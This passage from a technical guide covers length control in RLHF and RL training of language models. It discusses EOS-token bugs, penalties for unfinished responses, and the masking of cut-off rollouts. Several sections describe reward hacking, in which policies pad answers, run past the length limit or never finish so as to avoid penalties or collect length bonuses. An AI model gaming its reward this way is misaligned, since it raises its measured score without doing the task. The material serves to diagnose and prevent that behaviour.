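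Rescaling subtracts a running average from each score and divides by a running standard deviation. It did best on WebGPT, where it nearly halved the length with almost no loss in the judge's preference. Huang and colleagues found that a related step, reward whitening, which also rescales rewards by their spread, produced shorter summaries too. Rescaling is easy to try, but like any change to the scale of the scores, it changes the effective strength of β, so β needs to be checked again.

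### What shortening can cost

Hard problems often need long answers, and an average score can hide the harm from shortening them. Liu, Zhou and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model under three length limits, counting any cut-off response as wrong.

| Limit during training | Mean length | Mean accuracy on four benchmarks | Accuracy on AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 10,177 | 56.9% | 28.9% |
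| 8,192 tokens | 2,915 | 55.3% | 24.8% |
| 6,144 tokens | 2,009 | 52.3% | 20.2% |
| 4,096 tokens | 1,646 | 49.4% | 19.2% |

With the 8,192-token limit, average accuracy fell by 1.6 points, but accuracy on AIME fell by 4.1. More than 75% of the AIME responses had been longer than the limit, compared with 15% of those on MATH500, an easier benchmark.

Training can shorten responses without reducing accuracy. Wu and colleagues raised the same 1.5-billion-parameter model's AIME accuracy from 30.0% to 52.2% with a limit of about 8,000 tokens. They trimmed only unusually long responses to problems that the model solved every time, and added a targeted KL penalty to stop entropy from collapsing. Stronger models may have less room for shortening. In the same study, a 32-billion-parameter model rose from 72.4% to 73.2% with the 8,000-token limit but fell to 65.3% with a limit of 4,000.

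A higher generation limit can also improve the final result. When Khatri and colleagues raised the limit from about 14,000 to 32,000 tokens, the estimated final pass rate rose from 0.610 to 0.645. Learning was slower, so the lower limit would have looked better in a short test. The computing time needed to reach half of the total gain rose from about 2,500 to 11,300 GPU-hours.

Sometimes length settles without any intervention. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) also trained this 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, with fixed settings and a context limit of 16,000 tokens. Average length fell from nearly 8,000 tokens to between 4,000 and 5,000 by step 1,000, and stayed there for the rest of the run, which lasted more than 4,000 steps. Adding a graded penalty over the last 4,000 tokens lowered the plateau in AIME 2024 accuracy from 55% to 50% and lowered entropy from 1.2–1.4 to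 0.5–0.6, perhaps because the policy settled on short answers before finding out which approaches worked.

*JustRL* is good evidence for watching the length curve before adding a penalty, but its results cover only small models and mathematics. The model also started out wordy, and its answers were scored by an automatic check that doesn't reward extra text. A reward model that favours length keeps rewarding longer responses, so an RLHF run that uses one is less likely to settle at a sensible length without intervention.

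### Telling padding from useful length

A good first test is to sort responses from the SFT model and the current policy into length bands, as in the Singhal study, and compare the independent judge's ratings within each band. If the policy does better overall but not within the bands, its advantage comes from length. This test requires enough overlap between the two sets of lengths. The overlap was so small on WebGPT and Stack that the researchers also examined a run with a stronger KL penalty.

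An advantage that comes from length may still be real, because a longer answer can be more informative. A more direct test is to cut repetition and unnecessary caveats from some of the longer responses, then ask people to compare the edited and original versions blind. If they like the shorter version at least as much, the removed text was padding. People are preferable to a language-model judge here, which may also favour length.

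It also helps to track length separately for different kinds of prompts and responses:

- Growth on easy prompts that the SFT model already answered well is probably padding. A fixed set of such prompts makes it visible early.
- Growth mainly on hard prompts, accompanied by better ratings from the judge, is probably useful. The limit should stay where it is, or rise if many good answers are reaching it.
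- Growth mainly among low-scoring responses points to the division by response length, so Dr. GRPO's constant divisor is the first change to try.
- Growth among high-scoring responses that the judge doesn't rate any higher points to the reward model. A graded penalty can limit the damage while the team examines the preference data.

Whichever remedy the team chooses, the criteria for success should include the judge's assessment of responses to hard prompts. In the experiment with the 8,192-token limit, a 71% cut in length would have looked almost harmless if measured by average accuracy alone.

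## Checking that responses end properly

Length limits and penalties only work if the policy can end a response and the software detects the ending. At least one of these conditions failed in Run B, the invented example in which the truncation rate rose from 5% to 31%. The timing of the rise helps narrow down the cause. Mistakes in the SFT data or generation settings exist before the first update, so they usually cause heavy truncation from the first batch. If truncation starts low and rises later, the more likely causes are a reward that favours unfinished responses, a loss that leaves out the EOS token, or a policy that has switched to an end token the software doesn't recognise.

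### Learning to stop during SFT

A language model predicts EOS like any other token. Each SFT example should end with EOS, and the loss should include it, so that the model learns to give it a high probability once an answer is complete.

The commonest fault comes from padding. Training software processes several examples at once and fills the shorter ones with padding tokens up to a common length. It then labels the padding −100, a value that the loss ignores, as Hugging Face's *SFT Trainer* page explains. If the padding token and the EOS token share an ID, this rule also removes the real ending. AI Engineer, summarising a 2024 conference talk, gives a small example in which 42 is a content token and 2 is EOS:

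| Padding token | Tokens | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Same as EOS (2) | 42, 2, 2, 2 | 42, −100, −100, −100 |
| Separate (0) | 42, 2, 0, 0 | 42, 2, −100, −100 |

If the padding and EOS tokens share an ID, the model never trains on the ending. You can't detect the problem from the SFT loss, because one missing label among hundreds hardly changes the average. Huang and colleagues warn that such a model often keeps writing summary after summary. They used a separate padding token throughout, and their final policies always learned to end with EOS.

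Padding and EOS often share an ID because some tokenizers have no padding token and EOS is the easiest substitute. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py* makes this substitution automatically. Sharing the ID is harmless if the software finds the end of a response by looking for the first EOS, but if it discards every token with the padding ID, it also discards the real EOS.

A model may still end its responses properly when padding and EOS share a token ID. *PAD token set to EOS*, by PereLluis13, describes an SFT model and a later version of it that still seemed to end their turns, although the training recipe reused EOS as padding. The model may have learned to produce EOS before SFT, since pretraining data often has one between documents. A shared ID is therefore a good reason to test the model before paying to retrain it.

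The EOS token can also be missing from the data altogether. In *Learning to generate EOS tokens*, vwxyzjn found that SFT models never stopped because TRL's preprocessing could pass a text dataset to the trainer without adding EOS to the end of each example. Truncation can also remove the token, since the SFT trainer cuts examples at a maximum length. If only short examples keep their EOS, the model gets little practice at ending long answers.

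Training only on the assistant's messages can also leave the token that ends the turn out of the loss. Hugging Face finds the assistant's tokens using markers in the chat template, the pattern that turns a conversation into a single text. The loss misses the final token if the template places the closing marker before it.

The best way to repair these faults is to repeat SFT with correct labels, because reinforcement learning can only reward endings that the policy already produces some of the time.

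### When the model and the software use different end tokens

Many chat models have two end tokens. An end-of-text token marks the end of a document in pretraining, and an end-of-turn token closes each message in the chat template. Generation stops only when the newest token's ID is on the software's stop list. If the list contains only one of the two end tokens, a model can correctly end its answer with the other and then keep generating.

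Microsoft's phi-4 model had both the padding fault and this one. Its tokenizer originally used the end-of-text token to mark the beginning and end of a text and as padding. Unsloth, which makes fine-tuning software, warned that this could cause endless generation after fine-tuning. It proposed adding a separate padding token and using the end-of-turn token as EOS. In the discussion *Suggested tokenizer changes by Unsloth.ai*, a Microsoft developer replied in January 2025 that fine-tuning had used the end-of-turn token but pretraining had included the end-of-text token, which could cause problems. Microsoft tested the change and merged it.

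In *Intermittent nonsensical output*, ben-ubi asked the updated model for the capital of France. The model answered correctly, then started a new user turn and wrote a physics problem in Hindi. Adding the end-of-text token back to the stop list seemed to stop this.

Microsoft later measured the next-token probabilities after "The capital of France is Paris." The model assigned 72% to the end-of-text token and 27% to the end-of-turn token, but the stop list contained only the end-of-turn token. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token, so generation continued past the end of the answer every time. The fault appeared in two versions of Hugging Face's Transformers library and two of vLLM, a program for fast generation. Microsoft proposed putting both tokens on the stop list and keeping the separate padding token.

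In an RLHF run that samples at a temperature of 1, the model would fail to stop after this answer in about 72% of rollouts. The reward model might then score a correct answer together with pages of unrelated text. One sign of this fault is a stray word "user" after an answer. The word appears alone because software often hides the special tokens around it when displaying text.

The opposite mismatch may affect Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model. Qwen's official configuration lists a single EOS token, 248044. friday-and-co's *Qwen3.5-9B (+ generation_config.json)* identifies this as the end-of-text token, while chat turns end with 248046. According to that page, the 4- and 9-billion-parameter models lack the file that would list both, so vLLM and SGLang, a similar program, never stop at the end of a turn. The report comes from one user's modified copy of the model, but the generation test below would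 quickly confirm or rule out the problem.

These mismatches are easy to create because a downloaded model can store EOS settings in three files, and different programs read different ones. Forgather's *EOS Tokens and generate() Stopping Criteria*, a guide from a model-training toolkit, explains the rules for Transformers:

- `generation_config.json` decides where the `generate()` function stops, unless the caller supplies other stop tokens.
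- `config.json` matters only if that first file is missing.
- `tokenizer_config.json` has no effect on where `generate()` stops, even if it names the correct token.

NVIDIA's *Source code for nemo_rl.models.generation* shows that an older version of its NeMo RL training library uses the tokenizer's EOS token unless the user lists others. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer also takes one EOS ID from the tokenizer. Rollouts could therefore stop properly at one end token while the trainer checks for another, so it is worth checking whether the logged truncation rate counts those rollouts as unfinished.

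According to Forgather, an outdated `generation_config.json` is the most common bug after someone adds chat tokens to a base model by hand. Correcting the file requires no retraining, because the edit affects only where generation stops.

### Why the reward comes from the EOS token

A reward model computes an output at every token, but in Huang and colleagues' system its training loss uses only the one at EOS. They print the outputs for a response that ends "leave me alone?":

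| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | EOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model's output | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The response's score is 0.65. The reward model was never trained on what to output four tokens earlier, so the −4.63 there is not a low mark for an incomplete sentence. Huang and colleagues found that outputs before EOS were almost always negative in their models, but another reward model could just as easily produce high ones. A response without EOS therefore has no defined score, although the software still returns a number.

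Padding can also cause problems. Hugging Face's GRPO trainer takes the reward model's score from the last token that isn't padding. If the reward model uses the same ID for EOS and padding, that is the token before EOS, which in the example is the question mark, and the score would be 0.24 instead of 0.65. This may work if the reward model was trained the same way. But the model processes tokens from left to right, so its score at the question mark can't depend on whether EOS follows, and the reward would give the policy no reason to stop.

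A smaller mismatch can arise if the chat template adds a line break after the end-of-turn token. The reward model may then learn to score at the line break, while rollouts stop one token earlier. The score has to come from the same kind of token in reward model training and in rollouts.

### The EOS trick and how it can backfire

Developers usually handle missing endings with what Huang and colleagues call the "EOS trick", which gives responses without EOS a deliberately low reward. It has two forms:

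replacement: reward = c, whatever the reward model's output

subtraction: reward = output at the last token − p

Huang and colleagues describe replacing the score with c = −1, which they suspect OpenAI did in its original summarisation work. Hugging Face recommends subtracting a penalty p from the score, through a setting called `missing_eos_penalty`, and uses p = 1 in its example commands.

Whether a constant of −1 acts as a penalty depends on the scores that finished responses get. Huang and colleagues give scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model for several summaries of the same Reddit post. The last two columns below apply each form of the trick to these scores.

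| Summary | Score | Replacement, c = −1 | Subtraction, p = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO model, finished | 2.87 | 2.87 | 2.87 |
| Human-written, finished | −1.66 | −1.66 | −1.66 |
| SFT model, finished | −3.42 | −3.42 | −3.42 |
| Base model, cut off | −6.72 | −1.00 | −7.72 |

The base model's summary repeats itself until it breaks off mid-sentence. Even when its score is replaced with −1 for being unfinished, it still scores higher than both the human-written summary and the SFT model's short, complete one. A policy whose finished summaries all scored −3.4 would gain 2.4 points by never finishing them.

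GRPO would strengthen this effect. Suppose three finished responses to a prompt score −3.4, −3.1 and −2.9, and a fourth never ends and receives −1. The unfinished response gets an advantage of +1.7 and the three finished ones get negative advantages, so the update makes stopping less likely.

This example isn't very unusual. Human-written summaries average zero on Huang and colleagues' scale. If their scores follow a bell curve with the same spread as the largest reward model's scores on validation pairs, about 30% of the summaries score below −1.

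Even so, Huang and colleagues' final policies did end their summaries. A trained policy can score well above −1 by finishing (the PPO model scored 2.87), which gives it an incentive to finish. The risk of rewarding unfinished answers is greatest early in a run and on difficult prompts, where finished answers score badly. An average score well above −1 can hide those prompts.

Subtracting a penalty avoids this problem but has another. The reward still includes the reward model's output at a token where that output has no defined meaning, and the policy can learn to raise it. Unfinished responses are also the longest in the batch, so this output may be high if the reward model favours length. With a one-point penalty, an unfinished response with an output of 2 still earns 1, more than a finished response with a score of 0.5.

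### Setting the penalty

The right penalty depends on the scores in the run. You can find it by sampling the SFT model's responses to about 500 prompts, separating the finished responses from the unfinished ones, and scoring both groups with the reward model.

When c replaces an unfinished response's score, it should be slightly below the 1st percentile of the finished responses' scores, so that almost any finished response scores higher. The lowest finished score is less reliable because it depends on a single response. If finished scores average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5 and follow a bell curve, the 1st percentile is about −1.5, and c = −2 is a reasonable choice.

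A much lower constant also causes problems. If 5% of responses are unfinished, the standard deviation of all the rewards is 1.7 with c = −2 but 5.0 with c = −20. An algorithm that divides rewards or advantages by their spread would then give differences in quality between finished responses only about a third as much weight, so the policy would learn less about what to write, although it would still learn to stop.

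If p is subtracted from the scores of unfinished responses, it should be at least as large as the gap between high unfinished scores and low finished ones. For example, if the 95th percentile of the unfinished scores is 1 and the 1st percentile of the finished scores is −1.5, p should be at least 2.5. The value of 1 in Hugging Face's commands would be too small.

Replacing the score with a constant is usually safer, because the policy can't raise a constant by exploiting meaningless outputs. Either way, it helps to check separately the prompts whose finished responses score lowest, and to recalculate the penalty after any change to the reward model or the scale of its scores. The next section discusses whether a response cut off in the middle of a good answer deserves this penalty.

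### Tokens after the EOS

Some systems keep generating after EOS so that all responses in a batch have the same length. In the procedure Huang and colleagues reconstruct, the policy always generates 53 tokens. The software then finds the first EOS and replaces everything after it with padding before the reward model scores the response.

TRL's PPO trainer removes text after the end-of-sequence (EOS) token before scoring only if `stop_token` is set, and it is off by default. Hugging Face's benchmark command turns it on, but the quick-start command on the same page sets a missing-EOS penalty without it. Anyone who starts from the quick-start command should check that the reward model isn't scoring leftover text after finished answers.

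The loss and the KL penalty must also leave out the leftover tokens. Suppose a system always generates 1,000 tokens, an answer ends after 290, and each token has drifted by 0.05 nats. At β = 0.05, the KL penalty for the answer is 0.7 points. Including the 710 leftover tokens would add 1.8 points for text that no user would see.

The EOS token must stay in the loss. verl, another training library, uses a mask that is zero only for the tokens after EOS. If the zeros start one position too early, the policy gets no direct feedback on ending the response. This mistake is easy to miss because every other token still trains normally.

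PyTorch's documentation for a function that cuts responses at the first stop token includes short examples that make good test cases. With 2 and 869 as stop tokens and 0 as padding, the sequence 13, 2, 20 should become 13, 2, 0. The sequence 13, 30, 5 should stay unchanged and count as unfinished.

### Masking end tokens in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy on preference pairs without a reward model or rollouts. Its loss is −log σ(m), where

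m = β · [ log( π(y⁺)/π_ref(y⁺) ) − log( π(y⁻)/π_ref(y⁻) ) ]

Here π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the policy's probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, and π_ref gives the same probabilities under the reference model. Each response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, including the end token. Training therefore makes stopping more likely after the chosen response and less likely after the rejected one, even though both are complete answers to the same prompt.

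This gives the policy an easy way to lower the loss. Cutting the probability of the end token after the rejected response from 90% to 9% raises m by 2.3β, as much as making the rest of the response as a whole ten times less likely. But a policy that learns not to stop after rejected answers may also fail to stop after good ones.

Meta's Llama 3 report, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), describes models that could repeat the end of a response or stop abruptly when end tokens and other formatting tokens counted towards the DPO loss. Meta's researchers suspected that this happened because the tokens appear in both the preferred and rejected responses, so the loss pushes their probability up and down at once. They masked the tokens in both responses. The report gives no figures for the effect, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Comparing truncation rates before and after DPO is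 an easy way to check a particular model for it.

With the EOS token masked, DPO no longer trains the model when to stop, so the SFT model must already do this well. Masking the EOS token would be a mistake in PPO or GRPO, because the policy generates that token in its own rollout and the advantage there reinforces or discourages stopping at that point. Reward-model training also needs the EOS token, because the score is computed at that position.

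### A checklist for under an hour

These checks take about 55 minutes if the models are already loaded. They follow the EOS token from the SFT data to the loss.

1. SFT data (10 minutes). Take 1,000 examples after padding and masking, and find the last label in each that isn't −100. It should be the end token in every example that the software didn't truncate. Count the truncated examples separately.
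2. Tokenizer and chat template (5 minutes). Run one finished conversation through the template, convert it to token IDs and note which ID closes the assistant's turn. It should be on the stop list and differ from the padding ID.
3. Generation settings (10 minutes). Print the stop list that the rollout software actually uses, then have the SFT model answer 100 short questions at the training temperature. Nearly all the answers should stop by themselves. If a response reaches the limit, search it for end tokens. Finding one in the middle points to the stop list, and finding none points to SFT.
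4. Reward-model training (5 minutes). For 20 preference pairs and 20 finished rollouts, print the ID of the token at which the software reads the score. It should be the same end token every time.
5. Scoring of rollouts (15 minutes). Take 100 finished responses, including some to difficult prompts, and make a copy of each without its EOS token. Pass both versions through the run's full reward code, including the EOS trick. The finished version should earn more in at least 95 cases. If it doesn't, adjust the penalty before restarting the run.
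6. Tokens after the EOS (5 minutes). Run the two short PyTorch sequences through the training code, using its own stop and padding IDs. The loss mask should be 1 at the EOS token and 0 at everything after it.
7. DPO, if the model has been through it (5 minutes). Repeat the 100 short questions with the checkpoints from before and after DPO. If more responses reach the limit afterwards, try masking the end tokens in both responses and repeating DPO.

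## Deciding what happens to responses that are cut off

Even with a working EOS token, some responses reach the length limit before they end, so the training code needs a rule for scoring them. The right rule depends on whether the limit stopped endless repetition or a good answer that needed another hundred tokens. Truncation also affects prompts and the reward model's training texts, which the logged truncation rate doesn't count.

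### Shortening prompts

Huang and colleagues limit prompts to 512 tokens. Each prompt contains the name of the Reddit forum, the post's title and text, and then "TL;DR:", which cues the summary. If a prompt is too long, their software removes the last paragraph of the post and keeps the cue. In their example, this shortens a prompt from 519 tokens to 449. Cutting the prompt at 512 tokens would have kept more of the post but lost the cue, and the policy might then have continued the post instead of summarising it. In a chat model, cutting the end of a prompt can remove the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and cutting the beginning can remove the developer's instructions.

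Removing a whole paragraph avoids broken sentences but can lose information. In the example, the missing paragraph told what happened next. If annotators read the full post but the reward model receives the shortened one, a summary that correctly mentions the ending will seem made up. The policy and the reward model should therefore receive the same shortened prompt, and so should the annotators if the team is still collecting labels. If the last paragraph contains the user's question, or the post has only one paragraph, dropping the prompt is safer.

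### Shortening preference pairs

The paragraph rule works for prompts but not for the two responses in a preference pair, because the annotator compared the complete responses. Suppose two 400-token answers differ only in the last sentence, which gives the right dose of a medicine in one and the wrong dose in the other. Cutting both at 300 tokens makes them identical, so the reward model learns nothing from the pair.

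Truncation can do more harm when the two shortened responses still differ. If the answer with the right dose also had a clumsier opening, the reward model learns from the shortened pair to prefer clumsy openings. If only the longer response exceeds the limit, it loses its EOS token while the other keeps one. When annotators preferred the longer response, the reward model then learns to give high scores to texts that break off. Adding an EOS token to the shortened text doesn't help, because it marks the abrupt stop as a proper ending.

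The simplest solution is to shorten the prompt in the same way for both responses, then drop the pair if either response still doesn't fit. This removes long responses more often than short ones, so the reward model's length limit must be at least as high as the limit for rollouts. Huang and colleagues train their reward model on sequences of 638 tokens, including the prompt, compared with 565 tokens for a prompt and its rollout. Their rollouts stop at 53 tokens, but responses in their preference data can be as long as 169.

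### Four rules for rollouts

A run with an automatic check can score a cut-off response as wrong, give it an even lower reward, or mask it so that its tokens don't train the policy. In GRPO, the software can mask the response before or after it computes the average and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If it masks the response afterwards, that response's reward still affects the advantages of the other responses in the group.

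Suppose the policy writes eight responses to a problem. Three are correct and earn 1, three are wrong and earn 0, and two are cut off at the length limit.

| Rule | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong | Advantage if cut off | Sum for the six finished responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong (0) | +1.29 | −0.77 | −0.77 | +1.55 |
| Punish (−1) | +1.12 | −0.16 | −1.44 | +2.88 |
| Mask after computing the statistics | +1.29 | −0.77 | No update | +1.55 |
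| Mask before computing the statistics | +1.00 | −1.00 | No update | 0 |

If cut-off responses score 0, the average reward is 0.375 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so a correct response gets a normalised reward of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = 1.29. If they score −1, the average falls to 0.125 and the standard deviation rises to 0.781.

The last column gives a rough measure of how strongly the update favours finishing, whether or not the answer is correct. Punishing cut-off responses nearly doubles that pressure, but it also narrows the gap between correct and wrong answers from 2.07 to 1.28, so the policy learns less about correctness. Masking cut-off responses after computing the statistics removes the direct push against them but keeps some pressure to finish, because they still lower the average that finished responses are compared with. Masking them before computing the statistics removes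 this pressure as well.

The effects are more extreme in some other groups. If six of eight responses are wrong and two are cut off, scoring all eight as 0 produces no update. Penalising the cut-off ones gives each wrong answer an advantage of +0.58, so the policy becomes more likely to repeat wrong answers only because they ended. If six are correct and two are cut off, masking the cut-off ones before computing advantages leaves six equal rewards, so the group provides no training signal.

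A reward of −1 penalises being cut off only if wrong answers receive a higher reward. *DAPO* (2025), which introduced the GRPO variant of the same name, gives wrong answers −1 and correct ones +1. On that scale, a cut-off response with a reward of −1 counts as wrong, and GRPO's rescaling produces the same advantages as in the first row of the table.

Setting a masked response's advantage to zero removes it from the main part of the loss, but a KL or entropy term can still act on its tokens. The loss should be averaged over unmasked tokens only. Suppose six finished responses have 2,000 tokens each and two masked ones have 8,000 each. Dividing the loss by all 28,000 tokens instead of the 12,000 unmasked ones gives the finished responses less than half their proper weight. In PPO, the value model's loss should also leave out masked responses, since they have no valid reward to predict.

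### What the experiments found

The main comparisons date from 2025 and come from runs with verifiable rewards, mostly on mathematics. *DAPO* made the best-known case for masking, which leaves cut-off responses out of the loss. Giving these responses a low reward can discourage the sound reasoning that some of them contain. In an experiment with a 32-billion-parameter base model and a length limit somewhere between 16,000 and 20,000 tokens, masking made training more stable and raised accuracy on AIME 2024 from 30% to 36%. Masking was the first of several changes that together brought accuracy to 50%, so the experiment doesn't show how much it would have added with the other changes already in place.

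He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, reached a different conclusion. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit of 8,000 tokens, which cut off about 40% of responses at the start. Their explanation begins with a simple identity, which holds for each problem if cut-off responses earn 0:

average reward = share of responses that finish × accuracy of finished responses

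If 60% of responses finish and half of those are correct, the average reward is 0.30. If 90% finish and 40% of those are correct, it rises to 0.36, even though the finished responses are less accurate. Similarly, during the first 100 steps of their run, overall accuracy rose because fewer responses reached the length limit, while accuracy among finished responses fell sharply. Part of that fall may be because the finished responses now included answers to harder problems, which had previously been too long to finish.

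The team hoped that masking would make the policy improve its answers instead of just shortening them. When they masked before computing the group statistics, accuracy among finished responses kept rising, but so did the truncation rate, and overall accuracy fell. The team regarded this as a form of reward hacking, in which a policy improves its measured reward without getting better at the task. The example above suggests why this happens. A wrong answer gets an advantage of −1 and a cut-off response gets none, so a policy that can't solve a problem does better by writing until it reaches the limit.

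Masking after computing the statistics gave results between masking first and not masking. When the team then tested the models with a 32,000-token limit, which rarely cut off a response, all three were equally accurate on AIME 2024, but the one trained without masking used far fewer tokens. In the team's main run without masking, average response length fell from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 in this stage. Both length and accuracy rose again when the team later raised the limit, so scoring cut-off responses as wrong had not permanently taught the model to give short answers.

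*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested masking while training a 7-billion-parameter model in stages, with limits of 8,000, 16,000, 24,000 and 32,000 tokens. Each stage compared runs with and without masking from the same starting model. Masking clearly helped in the 8,000-token stage, at the start of which about 30% of responses exceeded the limit. The benefit was smaller at 16,000 tokens and almost gone at 24,000, and at 32,000 masking made the results worse.

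| Test after the 32,000-token stage | With masking | Without masking |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024, up to 32,000 tokens | 70.2% | 71.4% |
| AIME 2025, up to 32,000 tokens | 62.3% | 63.5% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming), up to 32,000 tokens | 45.1% | 48.0% |
| AIME 2024, up to 64,000 tokens | 72.4% | 73.0% |
| LiveCodeBench v6, up to 64,000 tokens | 45.7% | 48.7% |

The differences on AIME are small. The team estimates that sampling alone gives each AIME 2024 score a standard deviation of 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 points could easily be chance. The three-point gap in programming remained when both models were allowed twice as many tokens, so the unmasked model's advantage doesn't come only from fitting more of its answers within 32,000 tokens.

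The stages of this experiment differed in more than the length limit. Each stage after the first started from a model already trained with masking, and the later stages used harder problems. Scoring cut-off responses as failures may have helped at 32,000 tokens partly because three stages of masking had left the model with a wordy style. A run that starts at 32,000 tokens might give a different result.

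Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I: Tricks or Traps?*, found a similar pattern in 8-billion-parameter models. Masking helped substantially with a limit of 8,000 tokens and much less with 20,000, where it also led to longer responses. Many of the responses cut off at 8,000 tokens were long but still making progress, while more of those cut off at 20,000 were repeating themselves or failing to stop.

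To measure this, the team's software searches backwards from the end of each cut-off response for repeated text and counts the response as endless repetition if the amount exceeds a set threshold. During ordinary training of an instruction-tuned model, the share of cut-off responses that were repetitive gradually rose, but with masking it fell and stayed low. The team concludes that treating unfinished answers as failures damages the model's ability to predict the EOS token, and that masking protects that ability.

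A change in the mix of cut-off responses could also explain much of this result. For example, if 20 of 100 cut-off responses are repetitive and the other 80 are merely unfinished, penalties that teach the policy to finish 60 of those 80 raise the repetitive share from 20% to 50%, even though the number of repetitive responses stays at 20. Masking leaves more unfinished responses in the mix, which keeps the share low. The number of repetitive responses per batch is therefore worth logging as well as their share.

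*Tricks or Traps* also describes responses that give the correct answer and then ramble until they reach the length limit. An automatic check that searches the text for an answer can still give them full reward. Some cut-off responses then get a positive advantage, which teaches the policy to keep rambling. The check should give full reward only if the response ended by itself.

### Why the results disagree

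The share of cut-off responses that would have been correct explains much of the disagreement. A tight limit cuts off many such responses, and masking them keeps the policy from learning that their reasoning was bad. A generous limit mostly cuts off repetition and aimless text, which the policy should learn to avoid. This explanation fits the results from *AceReason-Nemotron* and *Tricks or Traps*, but it doesn't explain why masking helped one 7-billion-parameter model at 8,000 tokens and not another.

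The choice of problems may account for part of that difference. In the first stage, Liu, Yang and colleagues used relatively easy problems, most of which the much larger DeepSeek-R1 had answered in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A response that ran past 8,000 tokens on such a problem may well have been close to a correct answer. The two teams also started from different models, and He, Liu and colleagues made two updates per batch instead of one.

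Another possible reason is that "overlong filtering", the usual name for masking, can mean different things. *DAPO* describes masking the loss, which suggests that cut-off responses still count in the group's statistics. *AceReason-Nemotron* describes masking the whole sample without assigning a reward, which sounds more like leaving it out of those statistics. Only the Skywork comparison tests masking both before and after the statistics are computed, and the truncation rate climbed only when masking came first. A team that copies the technique from a paper should check which order its own software uses.

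### Is truncation the cause or a symptom?

Khatri and colleagues treat a high truncation rate as a warning, because rates of 10–15% usually preceded collapse in their runs with batches of 768 responses. In their stable runs with an 8-billion-parameter model, the rate stayed below 5% for more than 90% of training. With batches of 2,048, it occasionally approached 7% without destabilising the run. The rate for Scout, a much larger mixture-of-experts model, stayed below 2% throughout, perhaps because Scout was better at controlling the length of its responses and following the message that time was up.

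Which responses are cut off may matter more than how many, because long responses tend to come from the hardest problems. The researchers suggest that truncation does damage by shrinking the effective batch, since cut-off responses contribute nothing useful, but this doesn't fully explain the damage. Losing 15% of 768 responses leaves about 650 and raises gradient variance by about 18%, and the same team trained successfully with batches of 512, though with its improved recipe.

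Other evidence from these runs suggests that truncation is partly a symptom of instability. The baseline recipe became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, when more than 10% of responses were reaching the length limit. Adjusting the upper clipping limit extended stable training to about 5,000 hours. Computing the model's final layer in 32-bit precision extended it to about 6,000, and switching to CISPO, a loss that caps the weight of each token's update, extended it to about 7,000. These changes delayed the breakdown without targeting response length, so the rising truncation rate probably reflected a policy that was already deteriorating.

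The reward can also cause truncation directly. Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, tested an earlier proposal that adds a bonus for length to the reward for a correct answer:

reward = length/limit + correctness

With a limit of 3,072 tokens, a wrong answer of nearly that length earns almost 1 point, while a correct answer of 500 tokens earns 1.16. The policy can easily earn reward by writing more, even when it can't solve the problem. By step 54, the limit was cutting off 52.9% of responses, and accuracy had fallen badly.

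The team then kept truncation low with a length reward that rises until the response reaches half the limit and falls after that. When they moved the peak to the limit, responses quickly grew towards it again. Masking the cut-off responses wouldn't have fixed either faulty reward, because responses just short of the limit would still have earned nearly the full bonus. A reward model that favours length creates the same incentive, though usually a weaker one.

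Truncation can also cause instability. In the *DAPO* experiment, changing only what happened to cut-off responses made training more stable. Truncation can be both a symptom and a cause in the same run. A fault elsewhere makes responses longer, more of them reach the limit, and a poorly chosen rule for scoring them then adds noise to every update.

A test that takes little compute helps show whether the length limit or the policy is the problem. The current checkpoint continues about 200 of its own cut-off rollouts, up to twice the limit. If most of them finish soon and score about as well as other responses to the same prompts, the limit is the problem. If they keep going, repeat themselves or finish with poor answers, the problem is the policy, and raising the limit would mainly produce more bad text.

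### Choosing a rule

A truncation rate is hard to interpret without knowing whether it is rising or falling. The 7-billion-parameter run with an 8,000-token limit started with 40% of its responses cut off, but the rate fell quickly and training went well. The runs that collapsed at 10–15% had rates that rose during training. A high rate at the start of a stage with a deliberately short limit is therefore acceptable if it drops within the first 100 steps or so. The table below applies to steady or rising rates.

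You can sort the responses by taking the last 50 tokens of each and searching for the same sequence in the 1,000 tokens before them. Several copies indicate repetition. This test misses loops in which the wording changes slightly, so it is worth reading 20 of the remaining responses too.

| Truncation rate | Mostly repetitive | Mostly unfinished but sensible |
|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | Score as failures and change nothing else | Keep the current rule; masking will probably make little difference |
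| 5–10% | Score as failures; check EOS handling and whether the reward favours length | Raise the limit if memory allows; otherwise mask after computing the group statistics |
| Above 10% | Stop, return to a healthy checkpoint and find the cause | Raise the limit before continuing; if that is impossible, start with prompts that need shorter answers and mask after computing the statistics |

The boundaries at 5% and 10% come from mathematics runs with batches of 768, so they are only rough guides for other runs. A somewhat higher rate is probably acceptable with a larger batch. The length limit also matters, because a response cut off at 8,000 tokens on a problem that needs long reasoning has a reasonable chance of being good. With a limit of 24,000 tokens or more, scoring cut-off responses as failures is the better default unless the continuation test shows otherwise.

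Masking before computing the statistics isn't in the table because it creates an incentive for a poorly performing policy to leave responses unfinished. If a team has a good reason to use it, the run should stop once the truncation rate reaches a firm limit.

Masking cut-off responses, so that they get no update, needs more caution in RLHF than these experiments suggest. With an automatic check, the incentive to overrun disappears on problems that the policy always solves, because no finished answer scores below average. Reward-model scores almost always differ between responses, so nearly every group contains finished responses with negative advantages. The policy can then avoid those penalties on almost any prompt by running past the limit. A reward model that favours length makes this worse, because it already pushes the policy towards the limit.

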